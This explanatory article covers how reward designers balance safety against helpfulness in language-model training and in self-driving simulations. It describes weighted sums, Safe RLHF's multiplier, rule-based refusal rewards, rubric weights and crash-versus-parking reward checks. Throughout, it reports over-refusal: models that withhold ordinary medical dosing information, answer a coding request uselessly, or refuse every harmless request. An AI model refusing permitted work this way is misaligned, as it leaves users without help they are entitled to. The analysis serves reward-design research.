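|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a poison | Instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| How to make a poison | Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Maximum dose of a painkiller | Correct answer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Maximum dose of a painkiller | Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |

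Refusing the poison request earns a higher total reward than answering it once the safety weight is more than 0.9 times the helpfulness weight. Above 2.7 times, refusing the painkiller question also earns more than answering it. A developer who sets the ratio to 5 as a precaution gets a model that withholds ordinary medical information, which researchers call over-refusal.

The amount of safety data in a training set can have a similar effect to a reward weight. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed about 260,000 general examples with increasing amounts of safety data and trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the mixtures. Beyond a certain point, more safety data did not make the model consistently safer, and its general abilities tended to decline. The researchers call such models "over safe" because they refuse more often without understanding what is dangerous. A safe model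 has to distinguish, for example, acetaminophen, a common painkiller, from acetomorphine, another name for heroin.

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, trained the language model Mistral on paired answers, without reinforcement learning. Training on safety data alone gave an average safety score of 76.7, compared with 61.0 for helpfulness data alone, but it lowered the score on a helpfulness test from 11.0 to 4.3. The safety-trained model was unhelpful even on a request unrelated to safety. When a user asked for a code snippet of a Python loop, it merely confirmed that Python has loops.

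### Rules that switch between goals

Meta used an early alternative to the weighted sum for its Llama 2 chat models, described in *Llama 2* (2023). It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used the helpfulness score as the reward for most answers. It used the safety score instead if researchers had tagged the prompt as likely to lead to an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15.

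On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. On an untagged prompt, the reward for the other 45% would therefore depend only on their helpfulness. A higher cut-off would catch more unsafe answers but also flag more harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues rank answers in an order that no weighted sum can produce. A safe and helpful answer comes first, then a safe but unhelpful one, then a harmful answer with little useful detail, and last a harmful answer with a lot. Helpfulness has to raise the reward of a safe answer and lower that of a harmful one, but in a weighted sum it moves both in the same direction. They therefore multiply adjusted versions of the two scores instead of adding them. Their model scored 77.2 for safety, slightly above the model trained on safety data alone, and 13.3 for helpfulness.

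### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) built a limit on harm into reinforcement learning. They asked annotators to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. For a question about how to become a serial killer, an annotator could mark the detailed answer as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

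A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model was trained on the harm rankings to give more harmful answers higher scores. A limit on cost needs a threshold between safe and unsafe answers, which comparisons alone do not provide. The annotators therefore also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

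The goal of training was to

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ threshold

A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, combines the two parts into a single quantity for the policy to maximise:

average reward − λ × (average cost − threshold)

Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − threshold)

Here α is the step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while the cost is below it.

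In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues used a threshold of −3, a starting λ of 1 and an α of 0.04. The table applies these settings to three invented average costs.

| Update | Average cost | Cost minus threshold | λ before | λ after | Share of weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +5 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.35 | 1.21 | 55% |

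In the first update, the logarithm of λ rises by 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, which multiplies λ by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. In the second, the average cost is negative but still 2 above the threshold, so λ rises again. In the third, the average cost is 2 below the threshold, so λ falls.

The last column is λ / (1 + λ). Dai and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so the weights on helpfulness and harm always add to one. Raising λ therefore does not weaken the KL penalty, whereas raising one weight alone would.

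Each update to λ is larger when λ is larger, so a small multiplier changes slowly. A cost 5 above the threshold raises a λ of 1 by 22%, but a λ of 0.1 by only 2%. If a model stays well within its limit for a long time, λ shrinks and may be slow to rise again when harmful answers return.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, and applied the method three times. By human judgement, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, while helpfulness improved. These gains cannot all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also brought new human rankings, and before the second and third rounds the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

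### The comparison with seven fixed weights

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by training Alpaca-7B on reward − ν × cost, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Weights of 5, 10 and 100 improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.01 and 0.5 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

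The seven weights leave large gaps, with nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The fixed-weight formula also does not divide by 1 + ν. Unless the training program rescaled the result, a weight of 100 would have made the KL penalty about a hundred times weaker relative to the reward. Some of the damage at high weights may therefore have come from the overall size of the reward rather than the balance between helpfulness and harm.

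### The multiplier as a weight

Once λ stops changing, reward − λ × cost is an ordinary weighted sum. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that using some fixed λ gives the same best policy as enforcing the limit. Their result assumes bounded scores, a KL penalty and at least one possible policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit. The best policy then has the form given in the first section, with reward − λ × cost as its total reward R.

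Suppose a model can give either a full answer, with a reward of 1.0 and a cost of +1, or a cautious answer, with a reward of 0.6 and a cost of −1. Beta is 0.1, and the average cost must not exceed −0.5, so at most 25% of answers can be full. The table shows the best policy for two starting models, one that gives full answers 50% of the time and one that gives them 90% of the time.

| λ | Full answers (start at 50%) | Average cost | Full answers (start at 90%) | Average cost |
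|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | +0.96 | 99.8% | +1.00 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.00 | 90% | +0.80 |
| 0.255 | 25% | −0.50 | 75% | +0.50 |
| 0.365 | 4% | −0.93 | 25% | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | −1.00 | 2% | −0.96 |

The limit on average cost is −0.5 for both models. A fixed weight of 0.255 meets it exactly for the model that starts at 50%, but leaves the other model's average cost one point too high. That model needs a weight of 0.365. An adjustable multiplier would move towards the right weight in each run, whereas a developer using a fixed weight would have to find it by trial and error.

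The search for λ can be short because the average cost of the best policy never rises as λ increases. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues therefore find λ by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, then apply it to a finished model without retraining. If λ is instead applied during training, each candidate needs its own training run. The right weight also changes with the reward model, the cost model and the prompts, all of which changed between the rounds of Safe RLHF.

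By this theory, a well-chosen fixed weight could have matched Safe RLHF in the seven-weight experiment if training had reached the best policy each time. Real training stops earlier, so changing λ during training may itself help. The single run with a multiplier did better than the seven runs with fixed weights, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was because λ changed, because none of the seven weights was well chosen, or both.

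A limit and a fixed weight still behave differently when circumstances change. If the model meets the limit easily, λ shrinks towards zero and training stops sacrificing helpfulness for extra safety, whereas a fixed weight would continue that trade-off. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing and the penalty for harm increasingly outweighs helpfulness. A developer should therefore check that the limit is achievable before relying on it.

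### What an average permits

Dai and colleagues first wrote their limit as a requirement on every answer, then replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer. An average can hide rare but severe harm. Consider 100 answers from each of two invented policies:

| Policy | Costs of the answers | Average cost | Average of the worst five |
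|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 at −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Erratic | 98 at −4, 2 at +46 | −3 | +16 |

Both policies meet a limit of −3. The erratic policy gives two very harmful answers, but its other 98 offset them by being slightly more harmless than necessary.

A cost that can only be 0 or 1 prevents this kind of compensation, because its average is the share of harmful answers. But it treats a rude remark and a recipe for a bomb as equally bad.

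### A penalty for violations only

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

In the example with full and cautious answers, a plain weight of 0.365 takes the model that starts at 50% full answers down to 4%, which is far more cautious than the limit requires. If the penalty applied only to violations of the limit, any λ above 0.255 would in theory give exactly 25%, because once the limit is met, further caution lowers the reward without reducing the penalty.

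Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost of the best policy exceeds the limit by at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If rewards can reach 10 and λ is 30, the bound is 0.33, which is large on their cost scale of 0 to 1. Their proof also assumes that the best permitted policy has an average reward of at least zero. Reward-model scores can be negative, and without that assumption the bound doubles. The researchers chose λ by experiment and did not base it on the largest possible reward, so the bound gives little assurance about the models they trained.

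The choice of λ still mattered in practice. With values from 3 to 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) remained unsafe. With 30, every reply was in the safe region, but helpfulness fell sharply. One possible reason is that training estimates the average cost from small batches. A batch that goes over the limit by chance triggers the full penalty, so the model learns to stay well below the limit.

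The method also uses a new cost model, which learns from safe and unsafe labels alone. Pandit and colleagues argue that the rankings in Safe RLHF can drown out the labels. Five answers to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs, and in each pair one answer has to count as more harmful, even if both are safe. In one of their examples, the old cost model rated a warning that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical" as unsafe. To separate the effects of the cost model and the penalty, the researchers trained four policies and had people judge the answers:

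| Cost model | Training rule | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Penalty on violations | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Penalty on violations | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the cost model, which measures harm, raised the share of safe answers by 11 points, while changing only the training rule, which enforces the limit on harm, raised it by 6. Changing both raised it by almost 30 points.

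The prompts came from the researchers' own collection, which also supplied the training data for the new cost model. Other tests showed smaller differences. When people compared answers to 1,172 prompts, they preferred the new method to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. On XSTest, an outside benchmark of over-refusal, human reviewers found that the Safe RLHF model answered 221 of 250 harmless prompts that contained alarming words and refused 179 of 200 harmful ones. The new model answered 225 of the harmless prompts and refused 191 of the harmful ones.

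The two studies also report different accuracies for the original cost model. Dai and colleagues report that their cost models classified answers as safe or unsafe with an accuracy of 85% to 96%. Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF data and found that it rejected all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 58%. A difference that large suggests that the two teams used different versions of the model or different cut-offs.

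Certifiable Safe RLHF limits only the average harm score across answers. The researchers chose not to limit each answer individually because training would then depend on the single worst answer.

### A margin for error

A developer can only estimate the average cost from a sample, so a model that seems to meet the limit may actually exceed it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting some prompts aside. They train the policy under a deliberately strict limit, then test it on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper bound:

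upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of answers)

The value of t depends on the required confidence and is about 1.28 for 90%. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

The erratic policy's costs have a standard deviation of 7. With 4,000 test answers, the upper bound is −3 + 1.28 × 7 / 63.2 = −2.86, so the policy would pass a limit of −2.8. With 100 answers, the bound is about −2.1, so the policy would fail. A larger sample makes the average more certain, but the two severe answers in every hundred are no more acceptable.

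The researchers compared their method with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B, with one run for each of five limits. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met −9 and −12. A developer might get a similar result from Safe RLHF by aiming for a stricter limit than necessary. The reserved test adds a way to check whether the margin was wide enough.

In a further 30 runs with a smaller model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, no run produced an unsafe model. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a method that failed 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of no failures in 30 runs. Every model also passed the reserved test, so these runs include no example of the procedure rejecting one.

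The guarantee holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. People who rephrase harmful requests to get around a model's safeguards break that assumption. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that made zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses in Safe RLHF. It is therefore hard to tell how much harm a limit of 0 or −9 allows.

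### Limits on the worst answers

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full range of a new model's harm scores with the starting model's. In simplified form, the method sorts each model's answers from least to most harmful, compares the scores at each rank, and adds up the gaps wherever the new model is less harmful. The total has to reach a set amount. A developer can weight all ranks equally or give more weight to the most harmful ones.

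With equal weights, a large improvement in ordinary answers can satisfy this limit even if the worst answers become worse, because the limit counts only the ranks where the new model has improved. The researchers prove that the corresponding measure of risk falls by at least the required amount if the new model is no more harmful at any rank that carries weight. They report that training typically comes close to meeting this condition, but they do not guarantee it. If the new model is more harmful at some ranks, the added harm is subtracted from the improvement, and risk may fall by less than the required amount.

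Qwen2.5-3B was trained three times with each version. The share of safe answers was measured with the cost model used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared the models against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

| What the limit emphasises | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – | – |
| All ranks equally | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
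| A single rank | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Only the worst answers | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Worse answers, exponentially more | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Counting all ranks equally did not improve on Safe RLHF. The version that used a single rank had the lowest share of safe answers, and its results varied widely between runs. Putting more weight on the worst answers produced the improvement, which was modest on HarmBench and also varied between runs.

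The version that counted only the worst answers scored as more harmful on average than Safe RLHF, although its worst answers were less harmful. It also scored lower for helpfulness. The exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so it is the better choice for a general assistant. A medical service might accept less helpful answers to make severe harm rarer.

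## Weights fitted to ranked answers

A developer may not know whether to deduct 2 points or 5 for an insulting refusal, but can usually say that it is worse than a polite one. Such judgements are enough to calculate weights. The developer ranks several answers to the same prompt, and a program searches for weights that put the answers' total rewards in the same order.

OpenAI used this approach in 2024 to teach chat models when and how to refuse. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to rely less on human rankings of safety answers, which were slow to collect and went out of date when the company changed its policy. The rankings also reflected the annotators' own assumptions. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

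### From a written policy to a reward

The policy sorted requests into three groups. The model should refuse some briefly, such as a request for malware. It should decline others with sympathy, such as a request for methods of self-harm. It should fully answer the rest, including harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The researchers split the policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology", "it judges the user" or "it includes forbidden content". A language model acting as grader estimated the probability that each proposition was true. Rules then sorted combinations of propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The ideal reply to a request for malware apologises, says the model can't help, and stops. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer containing the malware ranks last.

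The total reward was

R = helpfulness score + w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + ... + wn × pn

where p1 to pn are the probabilities of the propositions and classes. There were 18 to 23 weights, depending on the type of request. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on comparisons that involved no unsafe requests.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, the four answers were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The rules determined the ranking, so nobody had to rank these answers by hand. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

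The program then chose the weights that minimised a hinge loss:

loss = average over ranked pairs of max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least one point. If the worse answer leads by half a point, the pair adds 1.5. With so few weights, the fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of request were enough.

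### Three refusals and many solutions

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the grader checks three propositions: whether the reply apologises, whether it judges the user, and whether it adds anything beyond the refusal. The policy ranks three replies:

| Rank | Reply | Apology | Judgment | Extra content | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A one-line apology and refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
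| 2 | The same, plus a paragraph on computer security | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | A lecture that calls the request disgusting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The helpfulness model favours longer replies, so its scores run in the wrong order. The weights have to reverse them.

The first two replies both apologise, so the apology weight cancels out when we compare them. For the first to lead by at least one point, 1.0 must be at least 2.0 + the extra-content weight + 1, so the extra-content weight must be at most −2. The second and third replies both have extra content, so the extra-content weight cancels out. For the second to lead by at least one point, the apology weight must exceed the judgment weight by at least 1.5. The first reply then leads the third by at least two points.

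| Apology weight | Judgment weight | Extra-content weight | Total, 1st | Total, 2nd | Total, 3rd | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | −10 | 6.0 | −3.0 | −12.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The first three sets of weights fit the ranking perfectly but score replies outside it differently. For example, if a bare "I can't help with that" and a reply that apologises and then insults the user have equal helpfulness scores, the bare refusal scores 1.5 points higher under the first set of weights and 1.5 points lower under the second. The ranking can't show which set is right, because the only reply that judges the user is also the only one without an apology. Ranking one more reply, with both an apology and an insult, would settle it. Mu and colleagues chose the faults in their flawed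 refusals at random, which makes this kind of confusion less likely.

They also used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In the example, the smallest weights that keep the full lead are 0.75 for an apology, −0.75 for judgment and −2 for extra content. Weight decay therefore splits the credit evenly between apologising and not judging, although the ranking doesn't support an even split.

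The helpfulness scores limit which weights work. If the scores double to 2, 4 and 5, the extra-content weight has to be −3 or lower, and the first two sets of weights leave the top two replies tied. The third set still works, but weights that large leave the helpfulness score with little influence and weaken the KL penalty. The developer therefore has to fit the weights again after replacing the reward model.

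### Testing the reward, then the model

Mu and colleagues call the fitting an inner loop. In the outer loop, they tested the combined reward on rankings they had held back, and could then add propositions or change the fitting method before running reinforcement learning. The helpfulness model alone did not separate ideal refusals from forbidden content. With the fitted weights and the largest grader, a flawed answer outscored the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for brief refusals and 1.5% for requests that the model should answer. With the smallest grader, these rates were 5% and 33%, so good weights could not make up for poor judgements of the propositions.

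The researchers then trained a model comparable in size to GPT-4 and judged its answers themselves, without knowing which version had written them:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety rankings added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Fitted rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The researchers prefer the fitted rules because these score best on a measure in which avoiding unsafe content and avoiding over-refusal count equally. A developer who cares more about unsafe content could reasonably prefer the human rankings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model trained on human rankings avoided forbidden content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with fitted rules.

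The first model trained with the human rankings refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the ranked sets for harmless requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model was trained on too few examples of unnecessary refusals. The researchers added more of these examples and retrained it. The rules avoid this problem because the grader checks each new answer for unnecessary refusals during training.

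Mu and colleagues also compared fitted weights with weights they set by hand, using a smaller model. They gave an ideal answer 1 point, an acceptable answer with flawed style 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3, and a disallowed one −1. In a second run they multiplied all four values by 10.

| Weights | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Brief refusals in the ideal style |
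|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

(The study's appendix appears to swap the headings of the first two columns. The table follows its text, which reports more over-refusal with hand-set weights.)

Multiplying the weights by 10 did not change their ratios but raised the share of ideal refusals from 3% to 68%. With the original weights, an ideal refusal scored only two thirds of a point more than a clumsy one, probably too little to outweigh differences in helpfulness. Fitting the weights gave the best style and the fewest unnecessary refusals of the three, but also the least safety. The low rate of unnecessary refusals was also partly due to example answers the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. Without those examples, the share of harmless requests it did not refuse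 fell from 93.7% to 88.8%.

### Weights from the spread of ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, calculate weights without fitting them to rankings at all. They had a language model rate both answers in about 70,000 pairs against ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they measured the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over all possible values. A rule's weight is then

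weight = exp(−entropy / 2) / (sum of the same quantity over all rules)

Suppose one rule's ratings are spread evenly over five values, which gives an entropy of 1.61. Another rule gives 90% of answers one rating and the other 10% a different rating, so its entropy is 0.33. If these are the only two rules, the first has a weight of 0.34 and the second has a weight of 0.66.

The method relies on a pattern in which rules with more evenly spread ratings were worse at picking out the answer people preferred. The correlation between the entropy of a rule's ratings and its accuracy was −0.84 on one set of human preferences, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined, though each figure rests on only ten rules. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, ENCORE's weights scored 88.5% and equal weights 85.5%. About three quarters of the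 gain came from one of the five tasks. The researchers did not train a policy with the reward.

Evenly spread ratings may resemble random guessing for these ten rules, as the study suggests, but they don't in general. A perfect rule that gave every preferred answer a 1 and every rejected answer a 0 would have the highest entropy possible for a two-valued rating. The largest weight would go to a useless rule that gave every answer the same rating, because its entropy would be zero, although its effective weight would also be zero. The study's mathematical proof doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that a high-entropy rule does not rate correct answers above incorrect ones. A developer with human preference data can measure each rule's accuracy directly.

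*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, chose rules separately for each pair of answers. From 100 rules, it selected the five that were relevant to the prompt and on which the answers differed most, then averaged them with equal weight.

### Importance weights in rubrics

Rubrics raise the same problem on a larger scale, because each prompt can have its own list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write the criteria and label each one by importance. In one version of the reward, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

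The importance labels made little difference. On 1,000 medical prompts, a model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%, and one trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were still useful.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the exact weights matter less than other training choices. *RUBAS* (2026) trained models to use tools safely, with separate scores for the choice of tool, the details passed to it, the final response and helpfulness. Fixed weights did about as well as weights that a language model chose for each task, differing by at most 3 points in safety and 1 in usefulness, but removing the final-response score cut safety by 12 points. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) varied the ratio between mandatory rules and recommended principles and found that it was not the main influence on training.

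In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they changed only the weights and kept the criteria and the verdicts on each answer the same. In one example with three equally weighted criteria, a wrong answer about the capital of France scores 2/3 and the correct one 1/3, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

Their method prompts a language model to judge which of two criteria matters more, for every pair of criteria and in both orders. It then finds weights whose ratios match these judgements as closely as possible. If correctness counts three times as much as each of the other two criteria, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. At a ratio of two, the answers tie. Asking the language model for numerical weights directly was less reliable, and those weights did worse than equal weights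 on two of six tests.

The researchers then trained three models with GRPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

For all three models, the better weights added nearly as much as, or more than, training with equal weights had added over no training. This result is consistent with the earlier ones, because Gunjal and colleagues tested rough labels and *RUBAS* compared two reasonable sets of weights. Weights also matter little when the criteria mostly agree on which answer is better. A further reason, according to Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, is that a criterion's points express how much it should count,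 not how well it separates the current rollouts.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also fits rubric weights to ranked answers, as Mu and colleagues did. Its system learned both the weights and the choice of criteria from about 36,000 pairs of answers. It picked the preferred answer 82.8% of the time on a difficult test, but only 64.3% when the six criteria selected for each prompt counted equally. The drop is probably so large because the system had learned to give some of the selected criteria very little weight. The study did not test whether the weights improve a model in reinforcement learning.

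One set of weights may not suit every task. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing in online retail, fitted weights to human preferences and tested them on new prompts. A single set agreed with people 85.2% of the time, compared with 87.1% for separate sets for each category of task and 89.0% for separate sets for each task. Fitting the more specific weights requires rankings for every category or task.

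### Whose ranking

The main objection to fitted weights is that whoever ranks the answers still determines the weights, and a precise number can make a contestable preference look like a measurement. In OpenAI's system, the rankings came from the company's policy, and the researchers assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria inherit the biases of the language model used in training. Sodhi, Li and colleagues warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026) that reward models trained on large collections of human judgements can absorb labelling errors and unintended biases.

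Weights set by hand also reflect someone's preferences, and they are harder to question. Few people could say whether −1.5 is the right weight for a judgmental tone, because that depends on the scale of the helpfulness score, but many more could argue about which of two refusals is better. Annotators' preference for a US hotline is easy to spot in a ranked answer but almost impossible to see in a weight.

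Some recent work also tries to show the reasons behind rankings. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), members of the public ranked answers to contested prompts, and the researchers paired the prompts with written criteria that anyone can inspect. Scores based on the criteria also predicted rankings that the researchers had held back. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses evaluators' overall scores to estimate how much weight they give each criterion. The same method can show whether a language model used as a judge weighs the criteria as people do.

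Being able to inspect the rankings matters most when people disagree. Suppose ten people compare a plain refusal with one that adds safety advice, and the two have equal helpfulness scores. Six prefer the advice and four prefer the plain refusal. The hinge loss is lowest when advice has a weight of 1, which is also the smallest weight that would reduce the loss to zero if all ten preferred the advice. The weight therefore doesn't show that four people disagreed, and readers can see this only if the developer publishes the rankings.

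## Safety against progress in driving

Rankings can also test weights already set by hand. Most people would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip that ends in a crash. If a reward gives the trip that crashes a higher total than staying parked, its weights are wrong. A developer can check this before training by calculating the two totals.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test on published research. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in depth, writing to the researchers for missing details. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten, which left nine rewards to test.

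### A crash that scores better than staying parked

A simulated car, unlike a chatbot, receives a reward at every time step, often ten times a second, and is trained to raise the total over the whole drive. A small reward for speed or distance, repeated hundreds of times, can therefore outweigh a large penalty that applies once.

Knox and colleagues calculated the total for a car that stays parked, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, and a car that arrives safely. These are five of the nine results:

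| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total than the parked car, including the first three in the table. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. Only the rewards for the intersection and the crowd ranked the three drives correctly.

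In the CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues describe it, the car earns 1 point per metre. It loses 0.00002 points for total damage to the car and 2 for leaving the lane, so the points earned over the 500 metres before the crash far exceed the penalties. The roundabout reward deducts 10 points for a collision, but at 5 metres per second the car earns them back in 0.2 seconds. In the third task, the car loses points whenever it is below the desired speed, and a parked car loses thousands before time runs out.

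Penalties for waiting can also cause trouble in the middle of a drive. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision, the car gets a higher total reward by driving into the obstacle than by waiting.

### Break-even odds

A reward can rank the crash below the parked car and still make far too little of it. Suppose a safe arrival is worth 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −c. If a share p of trips succeeds, the average reward for driving is p − (1 − p) × c. This equals zero, the reward for staying parked, when

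p / (1 − p) = c

At that point there are c successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues call it the indifference point, because driving and staying parked earn the same on average. To convert it into a distance, they count half a trip for each drive that ends in a crash:

km per crash = (c + 0.5) × trip length

With 10 km trips and c = 10, driving breaks even at one crash every 105 km. A developer who wants the break-even point at one crash per million km needs a c of about 100,000.

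For rewards on other scales,

c = (parked − crash) / (safe arrival − parked)

The intersection reward gives c = 9.1 / 1.8, or about 5. The trip is only 20 metres long, so driving breaks even at one crash every 0.11 km. For the crowd, c is about 25 and the trip is 40 metres, which gives 1.02 km. (The study's appendix prints the crash total for the crowd as −515.71. The reward's formula gives about −2,342, which also matches the final result of 1.02 km.)

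For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver crashes in the United States, which works out to roughly once every 2,000 km. Under all nine rewards, driving with that crash rate scored better than staying parked. Under the strictest, the one for the crowd, this remained true up to about 2,000 times that rate. The comparison is rough because intersections and crowds are more dangerous than an average stretch of road, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

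The formula is simpler when the reward is given for distance instead of arrival. If the car earns q points per km and loses K points in a crash, the expected reward from driving is zero at one crash every K / q km, whatever the length of the trip. A developer who awards 1 point per km and wants at most one crash per million km has to set the crash penalty at a million points.

The same method works wherever there is a safe default to compare with a risky option. For example, a language model can often decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c, then answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above c / (c + 1). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

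### Putting a price on a crash

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, so that the parts need no weights. Government agencies already price some risks this way. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to the passenger, a crash that kills one person costs as much as 580,000 trips are worth (c = 580,000), so driving breaks even at one such crash every 5.8 million km.

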